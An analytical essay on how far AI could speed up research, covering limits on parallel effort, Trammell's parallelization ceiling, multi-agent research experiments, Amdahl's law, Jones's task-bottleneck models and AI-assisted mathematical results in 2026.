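Parallel attempts are most useful when each one will probably fail. Suppose each approach takes a year and has a 20 per cent chance of working, and there is always another to try. One team needs five years on average. Five teams working at once need 1.5 years and ten need 1.1, but adding teams can never bring the time below one year. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) modelled the choice of how many approaches to run at once for the US Air Force. Running several looked best in the early, cheap stages of development and when the technical advance sought was large. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that backing more approaches is worthwhile when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to succeed.

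Coordination also takes time. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 1,000 has 499,500. Managers and shared records reduce the number of conversations, but reading the records still takes time.

### Buying time with more tests

Suppose a chemist has a million temperature settings, in order, and wants the lowest one at which a reaction works. Testing the middle setting rules out half of them, so with one test per round the search takes 20 rounds. Nine tests at once, evenly spaced, divide the range into ten parts, and six rounds are enough. With 999 tests at once, two rounds are enough. In general,

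rounds = log N / log(w + 1), rounded up

where N is the number of settings and w is the width, here the number of tests per round. The table gives the smallest width that achieves each number of rounds.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 4 | 31 | 124 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |

Running more tests in parallel can replace sequential rounds here, but the total number of tests rises steeply as the rounds get fewer. Cutting 20 rounds to 10 takes 50% more tests, while cutting two rounds to one takes 500 times as many. Each halving of the number of rounds squares w + 1, where w is the number of tests per round.

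λ is therefore not a constant in this problem. Speed is proportional to log(w + 1). At one test per round, 1 per cent more tests make the search about 0.7 per cent faster. At nine tests per round the gain is 0.4 per cent, and at 999 it is 0.14 per cent. Anyone who measured λ in a small laboratory and applied it to a huge one would expect far too much.

### When a few rounds are enough

Some problems need hardly any rounds. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples is infected and a laboratory can test mixtures of them. It could test half the samples together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, which takes ten tests in ten rounds. It could also run ten tests in a single round by numbering the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and preparing one mixture for each digit. The first mixture contains a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1, and the other nine follow the same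 rule for their digits. Reading each positive result as 1 and each negative result as 0 gives the number of the infected sample.

When several samples are infected, a one-round plan that is guaranteed to find them all needs a number of tests that grows roughly with the square of the number infected. Adding a second round reduces the total to within a constant factor of what a fully step-by-step search needs.

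Mathematicians have found something similar for bandit problems, which take their name from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. An experimenter chooses repeatedly among a few treatments of unknown quality and wants to waste as few trials as possible on the inferior ones. In a batched bandit problem, the results arrive only at the end of each round. With T trials in M rounds, the smallest guaranteed loss is roughly

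loss ≈ T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

if constant factors and logarithms are ignored. For a million trials, that is 1,000,000 with one round, 10,000 with two, 2,700 with three, 1,600 with four and 1,250 with five. An experimenter who could reconsider after every single trial would still lose about 1,000. Five rounds therefore do nearly as well as a million. The first round exposes the clearly bad treatments cheaply, and the treatments that survive differ so little that choosing the wrong one for a while does little harm.

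In both problems the experimenter knows all the candidates at the start. Finding the lowest point of a landscape with thousands of dimensions is much harder to do in parallel if each test reveals only the height and slope at one spot. Mathematicians have constructed landscapes on which running an enormous number of tests in each round barely reduces the number of rounds, because the experimenter needs the results of one round to know where to test in the next. Training a neural network is similar, since each adjustment starts from where the last one ended.

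### When the next experiment cannot be planned

The chemist could run all million tests at once, because the full list exists before the search begins. In most research, though, the result of one experiment determines what the next one should be. If each experiment had ten possible results, and each result called for a different follow-up, a laboratory could in principle run every possible follow-up in advance. It would need 10 versions of the second experiment, 100 of the third and, for a chain of 20, more than 10 billion billion experiments in all.

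Often one research step can't begin until another is finished. A biologist can't test a mutant strain before someone has made it, and researchers can't plan the follow-up to a result they haven't imagined. In these cases, adding researchers doesn't reduce the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) applies this reasoning to crash programmes like the Manhattan Project, which spend enormous sums to save time. Extra money speeds up research most when there are several approaches to try at once and each gives quick feedback. It helps less when known sub-problems have to be solved one after another.

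*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that science as a whole contains such a chain, because each conceptual breakthrough depends on understanding the results of the one before. If these breakthroughs make up 10 per cent of scientific labour, unlimited help with the other 90 per cent speeds science up about tenfold, which is close to Amodei's forecast for biology. But the 10 per cent figure is an assumption, and Amodei thinks that many discoveries are independent of each other, in which case several chains could advance at the same time.

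### Trammell's ceiling on research effort

The growth equation has no upper limit on the pace of research. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers always doubles the pace, whether the field starts with a hundred people or a hundred billion. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article that introduces the model from his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

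Trammell starts by contrasting research with production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same things twice. Two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery, and the second copy of the blueprint is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

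His example is a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the project, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later. Engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might let them rebuild the whole factory much faster. The limit is therefore a property of today's tools and can rise as the tools improve. In simplified form,

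effective research effort = research inputs or the ceiling, whichever is lower

Trammell calls anything that raises the limit on how much research can be done in parallel "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, which lets a single project use more compute productively.

Whether automated research still leads to an explosion depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

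- If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, the standard model's conclusions hold.
- If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology itself, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Suppose each doubling of technology takes twice as much research effort as the last and quadruples the supply of AI researchers. Without a ceiling, each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. In the lower two rows, research has already reached the ceiling.

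| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of technology | 1st doubling | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 4th doubling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold or more | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | Infinite after 24 months |
| Threefold | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months | Infinite after 36 months |
| Twofold | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Exponential |

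This changes how to read the historical estimates of λ/β for AI software. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than the ceiling did, so the historical record contains little information about the ceiling. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, his model gives no explosion either. If they have improved faster, an explosion is possible but no longer certain, because it also depends on a quantity that hardly anyone has measured.

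AI research can be done in parallel only up to a point, for two reasons. First, training runs and experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each run. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they coordinate, so that their plans differ and they can learn from each other's results. A company can't avoid these limits by trying every possible AI model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters had only two possible values, a device that stored all the combinations would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

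AI teams may still be able to do much more research in parallel than human ones. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context as existing ones, so they don't need years of education. They can share code and experiment logs directly. They presumably won't leave to found a competitor, as human researchers sometimes do. They might eventually also vary more in how they think than people do, because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain.

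AI copies are currently much more alike than people are, which Trammell considers a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks switching from human to AI researchers could greatly raise the ceiling on parallel research once. After that, the ceiling can rise only as fast as research on coordination and faster experiments allows.

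### Experiments with growing teams of AI agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring how much progress each group makes. Several recent experiments come close to this.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave each AI agent a two-armed robot and let the agents develop control programs for physical tasks. The agents tested different ideas and copied what worked from each other. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild existing programs, including the document converter pandoc, from scratch without internet access. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) entered one to eight agents, each with its own graphics processor (GPU), in 30 machine-learning competitions and compared their scores with those of human entrants.

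The table shows how long teams of different sizes took to reach the same result. λ is the value that would produce that speedup.

| Task | Agents | Time | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots push a block into position | 1 → 8 | 5 hours → 2 hours | 0.44 |
| Robots insert pins | 1 → 8 | over 1.5 hours → 40 minutes | about 0.4 |
| Rebuild pandoc well enough to pass 30% of tests | 8 → 128 | 90 minutes → 30 minutes | 0.40 |
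| Machine-learning competitions | 1 → 8 | 24 hours → 2.4 hours | 1.1 |

The pandoc times are approximate because the published comparison gives scores at half-hour intervals. The last row comes from a formula that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to their results, but the raw scores are consistent with it. Using 24 GPU-hours in each case, eight agents beat 59.9 per cent of the field in three hours, while one agent beat 56.8 per cent in 24 hours.

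A λ above 1 seems to contradict the idea of duplicated work. It probably arises because a single agent gets stuck improving one mediocre solution, while a team keeps several and can combine them. That advantage ran out quickly. After 24 hours, four agents scored 71.2 and eight scored 71.8, and after 72 hours the four were slightly ahead. Eight agents that shared nothing improved fast at first but levelled off at about the score a single agent eventually reached.

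Returns to adding agents also fell in the largest experiment. After six hours of rebuilding pandoc, one agent's program passed 34 per cent of the tests, compared with 51 per cent for 128 agents and 55 per cent for 1,024. Each doubling of the team added an average of 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. Rebuilding a program is easier to divide than research, because the agents know from the start what the finished product should do.

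Larger teams also use more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for each result. With eight robots, the tokens needed for a successful program rose much faster than the time fell. According to Xiao and colleagues, agents in larger teams spent more of their time summarizing each other's work and less operating their robots.

Comparisons at equal cost disagree. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared a single agent with one that delegated parts of a programming job, typically to seven to ten others. The team did no better for the same money. On one of the two sets of tasks, it was ahead early on because the tests checked each part of the program separately. On the other, it had no early lead because no test could pass until the file connecting the parts existed, and the team wrote that file later than the single agent did.

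In *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), a group of agents reached 79.4 per cent on similar tasks, against 65.1 per cent for a single agent with a comparable compute budget. But only five agents worked at any one time, so their 500 work sessions formed a series at least 100 sessions long. The single agent had stopped improving, while the group kept building on a shared record of earlier attempts. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of keeping and reusing work than for the value of running many agents in parallel.

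In the same project, two teams of 12 agents each spent 72 hours improving a language model's architecture, one with eight GPUs for experiments and the other with four. The final prediction error was 2.890 for the eight-GPU team and 2.894 for the four-GPU team, compared with 3.147 for the original design. One part of the eight-GPU team's solution began as a failed experiment that another agent picked up again two days later. Doubling the number of GPUs made almost no difference here, but a single pair of runs isn't enough to rule out a benefit in other cases.

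Two papers tested teams of agents on the task closest to Trammell's proposal, making a small language model called nanochat train better, and got conflicting results. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three other tasks, by 21 per cent in one case, but not on nanochat. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a group of agents needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. The group had split itself into teams for architecture, training schedule and optimizer. Starting from a well-tuned version, it also found an improvement that the single agent never proposed in 100 attempts.

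Specialization may explain the difference. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested this by having agents speed up programs that run on graphics chips. In all seven comparisons, agents that shared results and had specialized roles produced faster programs than agents that only shared results. The reduction in running time ranged from 1 to 34 per cent.

Agents can duplicate each other's work even when they share information. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that could read each other's notes and results while rewriting a piece of software. Two of them independently chose the same next step before either had anything to show. One then posted a note claiming a line of work, but the other duplicated that work anyway, because it would have seen the claim only if it had reread the right note. In *ResearchGym* (2026), letting an agent run several experiments at once made its results worse,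 because it spent its time sorting out jobs that had failed or returned nothing. That test used models from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may handle parallel jobs better.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts the most impressive parallel run. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand of its agents had taken 88 hours to produce a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Formalizing the proof and checking it by computer took another 17 hours. If all the agents worked throughout the 88 hours, they used about a century of agent time. Nobody knows whether a thousand agents would have taken ten times as long, taken only slightly longer or never finished, because there was no second run to compare.

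### More copies, faster copies and smarter copies

The ceiling applies only to the number of researchers. AI could also speed up research by thinking faster or better, with very different effects. The earlier example was a project of 20 successive one-day experiments, each of which needs ten days of human thought.

| AI researchers | Length of project |
|---|---|
| One copy at human speed | 220 days |
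| Ten copies that cannot divide the thinking | 220 days |
| Ten copies that divide it perfectly | 40 days |
| One copy at ten times human speed | 40 days |
| One smarter copy that needs half as many experiments | 110 days |
| One copy that is both faster and smarter | 20 days |

An AI copy that thinks ten times as fast can do the thinking of ten ordinary copies by taking their tasks in turn. Ten ordinary copies can match it only when the thinking can be divided up. The single fast copy also avoids duplicated work and meetings, but thinking faster doesn't shorten the experiments.

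Only the smarter copies reduce the number of experiments. They may choose a better method or see sooner that an idea won't work. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives some evidence of how much a model's quality matters. The company had 18 AI models try to reduce the number of training steps that a small language model needs to reach a set level of performance. Claude Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps within 24 hours. The older Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 3,180 by then, and its best result in about three days was 3,018.

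More experiments produced a smaller improvement in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Two agents using earlier models made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks and lowered the human record by 2 per cent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The two sets of results may not be directly comparable, and a record that people have already worked hard to lower is difficult to improve by any method.

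Forecasters sometimes convert better researchers into an equivalent number of ordinary ones so that they can use the standard growth equation. Suppose tripling the workforce makes research 1.5 times as fast, and a small step up in ability does the same. Ten such steps would make research 58 times as fast and count as 59,000 times as many researchers. The gain comes from ability, so a laboratory could achieve it even though it couldn't usefully employ that many extra copies of its current staff. But the calculation assumes that the tenth step helps as much as the first.

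Trammell notes that most models of AI improving itself rely mainly on a growing number of researchers. The ceiling on parallel research would therefore affect their forecasts the most. If most of the gains came from faster or smarter AI instead, the ceiling would matter less, and the time experiments take would matter more.

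## How the slowest step limits a whole field

When AI speeds up one part of a project, the other parts take up a growing share of the time that is left. Computer scientists describe the resulting limit with Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If a part that takes a share p of the time becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 20 spent on thinking and 80 on experiments. With an AI that thinks ten times as fast, the project takes 82 days. An AI that thinks infinitely fast saves only two more days, for a total speed-up of 1.25 times.

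The share of the time that AI can speed up matters more than how fast the AI is. Infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace of a project if thinking takes half the time, but would raise it a hundredfold if thinking takes 99 per cent. As AI improves, the steps it can't speed up take a larger share of the time. Experiments take 98 per cent of the time in the 82-day project, so making them twice as fast would almost double its pace. In the original project, the same change would have made the pace 1.67 times as fast.

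### Research as a combination of tasks

Amdahl's law describes a single project with a fixed division of time. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a more general model for whole fields. (Charles Jones, whose growth equation appeared earlier, is a different economist.)

Benjamin Jones divides a field's research into many tasks. Machines do some of them and people do the rest, and the machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The output of each task is the money spent on it multiplied by how much work each dollar buys. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks so as to make the fastest progress. The outputs then combine into the pace of the field:

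pace = (average of output^θ)^(1/θ)

θ (theta) is how far a strong research step can make up for a weak one. The table shows what it does when a field has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and one of them rises to 100.

| θ | Type of average | New pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary (arithmetic) | 50.5 |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 |
| Minus infinity | The lowest value | 1 |

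When θ is −1, the pace here can at most double, even if the improved task becomes infinitely productive. Amdahl's law uses the same kind of average for speeds.

In his April 2026 talk *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones reduced the model to three questions about any field: what share of the research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the tasks depend on each other. His example is GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. A promising candidate is often only the start of a research project, because someone still has to find out whether the material is useful.

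### The arithmetic of infinitely good machines

Most of Jones's worked examples set θ at −1. Labour takes about two-thirds of research spending in US and OECD figures, so machines and other inputs take a third. Suppose machines became infinitely good at every task they already do. At this θ, a task's share of the spending equals its share of the delay, so removing a third of the delay makes research 1.5 times as fast. The machine tasks also stop needing a third of the budget, so the laboratory can put 1.5 times as much into the human tasks. The combined gain is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. In general,

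maximum speed-up = (1 / share of today's spending that goes to the remaining tasks)²

Much of the non-labour third goes to buildings, materials and instruments, which better AI doesn't replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, the tasks it doesn't cover account for five-sixths of today's spending, and the maximum is (6/5)², or 1.44.

AI can also take over tasks from people. The next table assumes that machines are infinitely good at every task they do, including those they have just taken over.

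| Human tasks that AI takes over | Remaining tasks' share of today's spending | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2/3 × 0.75 = 1/2 | 4 |
| 50% | 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3 | 9 |
| 90% | 2/3 × 0.1 = 1/15 | 225 |

The maximum of 225 also assumes infinitely good telescopes and centrifuges. If AI took over 90 per cent of the human tasks but half of the machine tasks stayed as they are, the remaining share would be 1/15 + 1/6, and the maximum would fall to 18. If AI took over 25 per cent of the human tasks, with half of the machine tasks still unchanged, the maximum would fall from 4 to 2.25.

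AI usually speeds up progress more by taking over more tasks than by getting better at the ones it already does. Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. In his model, that requires AI to take over about half of the tasks people do now, however good it is. If AI took over 60 per cent of them, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80 per cent only about 10 times. Amodei's millions of geniuses would therefore fall short of a tenfold speed-up in any field where people still had to do more than half of their present tasks. Automation without better machines would fall short too. If machines start with half of all tasks and a third of the spending, and then take over everything at their present quality, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast.

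Even the smallest of these gains would be large by historical standards. Raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year is a 1.44-fold increase. Over 150 years, it would multiply living standards by about 47 instead of 15.

But each figure is a one-time speedup, and a field that gets harder as it advances will gradually lose some of the gain. Growth would be super-exponential only if AI kept taking over more of the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues' model of explosive growth has the same requirement.

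### Money and waiting time

The squared formula assumes that spending more on the remaining tasks speeds them up in proportion. In the 90 per cent case, removing the automated tasks makes research 15 times as fast, and spending 15 times as much on the rest makes it another 15 times as fast. If λ for the remaining work is 0.5, because the extra people get in each other's way, the second speedup is only 3.9 times and the maximum total speedup is 58 times. If extra people don't help, the maximum is 15 times, as in Amdahl's law.

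Waiting for a result is a task of this last kind. Suppose a medical study takes one year of preparation and analysis, which uses 80 per cent of the budget, and five years of following patients, which uses 20 per cent. If AI did the preparation and analysis instantly and at no cost, the formula would allow 25 times as much progress per dollar. But the study would take five years instead of six, which is only 1.2 times as fast.

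A field could use the savings to run many such studies at once, but that would not shorten a chain in which each study depends on the last. Benjamin Jones's model measures progress for a given budget and does not separately account for how many steps must be done in sequence. The limits it sets on progress are therefore too high for fields where the slow step costs little money.

### Where the estimate of θ comes from

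The value of −1 comes from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, a 2019 paper by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They used data on hundreds of scientific and technological fields to estimate how different people's contributions combine. According to Jones, θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one, so a team's result is closer to what its weaker members would achieve.

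The study varied the people and not the machines, so applying its result to machines is a large step. A weak co-author and a slow experiment may both hold a project back, but a strong co-author can rewrite a weak one's section, and no researcher can make up for the time cells need to grow. The value for tasks could therefore be lower than the one for people. It could also be higher if AI systems can make up for each other's weaknesses better than human colleagues do.

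The exact value of θ matters a great deal at high levels of automation. The exponent in the formula is 1 − 1/θ, which equals 2 only when θ is −1.

| θ | AI takes over 25% of human tasks | AI takes over 90% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8 times | 3,375 times |
| −1 | 4 times | 225 times |
| −3 | 2.5 times | 37 times |

A median also hides differences between fields. Benjamin Jones proposes measuring θ separately for each field by giving AI systems a research goal, varying how well they do individual tasks, and recording how the result changes. PaperBench, which tests how well AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, already splits that work into 8,316 separately graded tasks.

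He also argues from history that θ is low. Inverting a large matrix for a regression, a standard statistical method, would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones (2026) uses the same example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and points out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Benjamin Jones considers AlphaFold a similar case, since much better predictions of protein structure have not by themselves made drug design much faster.

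These examples rule out a θ near 1 but are weaker evidence against a θ near zero. If a lifetime is 50 years, the computer is about 26 million times as fast. But if regressions make up 5 per cent of economics and θ is zero, the whole field would be only 2.4 times as fast. An increase of that size could go unnoticed if ideas were getting harder to find over the same decades.

In some fields, sensitivity to mistakes is a better guide to θ. If one failed step can ruin the whole project, as a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, θ can't be above zero.

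### Slow fields hold back the whole economy

Bottlenecks are probably nested. Slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields hold back the economy. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

Suppose an economy has two equally important halves that combine with a θ of −1. Productivity doubles every year in one half and grows by 2 per cent a year in the other. If no workers move between the halves, total output grows by 35 per cent in the first year. In the eleventh year it grows by only 2.1 per cent, because the fast half is by then so productive that improving it further adds almost nothing, and the slow half limits total growth. Economists call the underlying problem Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

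Health is similar, since the failure of any vital organ can kill. If four diseases each cause a quarter of deaths, a perfect cure for one leaves three-quarters of the risk. Living much longer in good health would require progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions, including those slowest to study.

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, measure this effect in the US economy. They call the essential tasks that machines have not taken over "weak links". If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, then

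total output rises by a factor of (1 / (1 − s))^(−1/θ)

Software is about 2 per cent of the economy. With a θ of −1, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by about 2 per cent. Half of all paid work is about a third of the economy, and doing it infinitely well would raise output by 50 per cent. Jones and Tonetti themselves use a lower θ, about −2.3, which reduces these gains to 0.9 and 19 per cent. With a θ of −1 and the same one-third share, Benjamin Jones's formula multiplies output by 2.25, because he lets the freed budget move to the remaining tasks.

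They base their choice mainly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. They also provide some evidence from machines, which Ahmadpoor and Jones's estimate lacks. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have risen. This supports a θ below zero for the economy, although θ could be different for research.

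### Will growth accelerate while weak links remain?

US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, while electric light, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). These inventions may still have kept growth from slowing.

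Jones and Tonetti find that past growth came mostly from using machines for more and more tasks. If no further tasks had been automated after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the US private sector would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Benjamin Jones also finds that the range of tasks matters more than excellence at a few. The data are weak, though, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks were automated in which year, a measurement they call "heroic". If tasks were automated half as fast as estimated, their lower limit on how much faster machines have improved than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

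They then simulate future growth as machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Charles Jones gives 13 per cent for 2040 in slides from May 2026 that have the same title as the working paper.

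In the simulations, weak links therefore delay an explosion until the last ones are gone, but don't prevent it. If 5 per cent of tasks always need people, however, infinitely good machines at the other 95 per cent raise output 3.6 times, and growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

### If AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this framework but expects the human weak links to disappear much sooner. The post predicts that AI and robots will outperform people at every task that growth depends on by about 2030, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Once no essential task needs a person, it no longer matters how much slow human work would have limited the other tasks.

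The disagreement is mostly about how fast machines take over the tasks that people still do. In Jones and Tonetti's historical simulation, that rate starts at 1.7 per cent a year, which would halve the human share in about 41 years. In their computer-industry version, it is 4 per cent, which would halve the share in about 17 years. In Tadepalli's figures for AI research, each doubling of time horizons automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work, which implies a halving about every 100 days.

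At a θ of −1, halving the tasks that people must do quadruples the maximum pace of research if machines are infinitely good at the rest. Bottlenecks that shrank at Tadepalli's rate would hardly slow the field, but those figures describe only work on computers. If people instead always had to do 5 per cent of their present tasks, the maximum would be 900 times today's pace if the freed budget moved to those tasks, and 30 times if it didn't.

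Both sides also treat human labour as the main scarce resource, though Bayesian Investor expects other limits, such as energy, after 2030. A robot can replace the technician who feeds the mice, but the mice will still age at the same rate.

### Redirecting research around the slow step

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti treat new ideas as a general improvement that spreads across all tasks. But companies have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them up. In the 100-day project, these incentives grow when AI speeds up the thinking. Halving the experiment time saves 40 days with or without the speedup, but with it, those 40 days are almost half of the whole project.

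Researchers can also choose a method that avoids the slow step. Suppose a laboratory can answer the same question in two ways:

| Method | Thinking | Experiments | Total now | Total with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly experiments | 20 days | 80 days | 100 days | 80 days |
| Mostly calculation | 280 days | 20 days | 300 days | 20 days |

Today the laboratory picks the first method. If thinking were instant, it would switch to the second and finish five times as fast, even though Amdahl's law limits the speedup of its current method to 1.25 times. Limits calculated from how scientists now spend their time or money can therefore be too low, because scientists chose their methods when thinking was slow or expensive.

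Nobody knows yet how often such a switch is possible. The second method has to answer the original question, and for many questions in medicine, no calculation can do that yet. Researchers could instead move to questions that are quicker to study. They would make more discoveries, but progress on easy diseases is a poor substitute for progress on hard ones, so the double bottleneck would remain.

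### When the list of tasks changes

Both economic models start from a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti recognize that some tasks, such as repairing a computer, did not always exist, but they treat new technology as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

This works well when the new procedure does the same job, but poorly when a discovery makes the job unnecessary. The model treats such a discovery as a sudden jump to infinite productivity at one task, which can't be predicted from a steady past rate of automation. Similarly, Coey notes that the growth equation's λ and β come from decades in which only people did research. AI may make earlier work easier to find and combine, which could change both. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas,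 so it can't represent AI improving itself.

New tools can also create tasks that only people can do, at least at first. Benjamin Jones recounts that computers made key calculations in particle physics radically faster, but people still do a high share of the important research tasks there. AI that makes mistakes also adds work, because someone has to check its results. Jones expects that how much of the research AI can take over will depend partly on how well it can check itself.

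## Research done on computers: mathematics, software and AI itself

A computer can often check a proof or a program within hours, and an AI company can add another AI researcher as soon as it has the chips to run one. Mathematics and software therefore have some of the shortest research cycles in science, and their AI researchers are among the cheapest to copy. If abundant AI labour can accelerate any kind of research, the effect should appear first in these fields.

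### Famous problems solved in 2026

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

By July, the AI model Fable had helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture states that if the determinant measuring how much a polynomial transformation stretches space is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial transformation can undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

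Two standard assumptions of theoretical computer science were disproved in October 2026. They concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. For an input of size n, the standard methods take about n² and n³ steps. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower either exponent, and had argued from this that many other problems are hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

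In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out.

### Why cheap checking allows many attempts at once

The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. A computer can check such an example by calculating the determinant and confirming that the transformation sends two different points to the same place, which a reversible transformation can't do.

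Cheap checking matters because running attempts in parallel helps most when nearly all of them will fail. Suppose each attempt takes a day and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A single AI would need 1,000 days on average. If 5,000 copies work independently, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one succeeds on the first day. (Copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas, so the real chance would be lower.)

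But someone then has to find the correct answer among 5,000, many of which may look convincing. At a week per answer, checking them all would take a mathematician almost a century, while a hundred computers that each needed ten minutes per answer would finish in a little over eight hours.

The 2026 results varied in how easy they were to check. Experts had to read the unit distance proof. A computer could check the Navier–Stokes proof described earlier, but only after it was translated into a formal language. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians intended, but that statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

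### Has mathematics accelerated?

The rate at which famous mathematical problems are solved has certainly jumped. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In 2026 alone, AI helped to settle another from the list, the Riemann hypothesis, and a version of a third, the Navier–Stokes problem.

A jump in the number of problems solved is weaker evidence of super-exponential growth than it may seem, because it can come from clearing a backlog. Suppose there are 100 famous open problems and a new AI system can solve 30 of them. If improvements then let AI solve ten more every year, the number solved falls from 30 in the first year to ten in the second, even though AI is still improving. AI companies also chose famous problems as targets, so these results are weak evidence of the pace in the rest of mathematics.

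On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to using major mathematical problems as a benchmark for AI. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues (September 2026) accept that AI can now solve such problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the companies' push to treat them as a benchmark harms mathematics.

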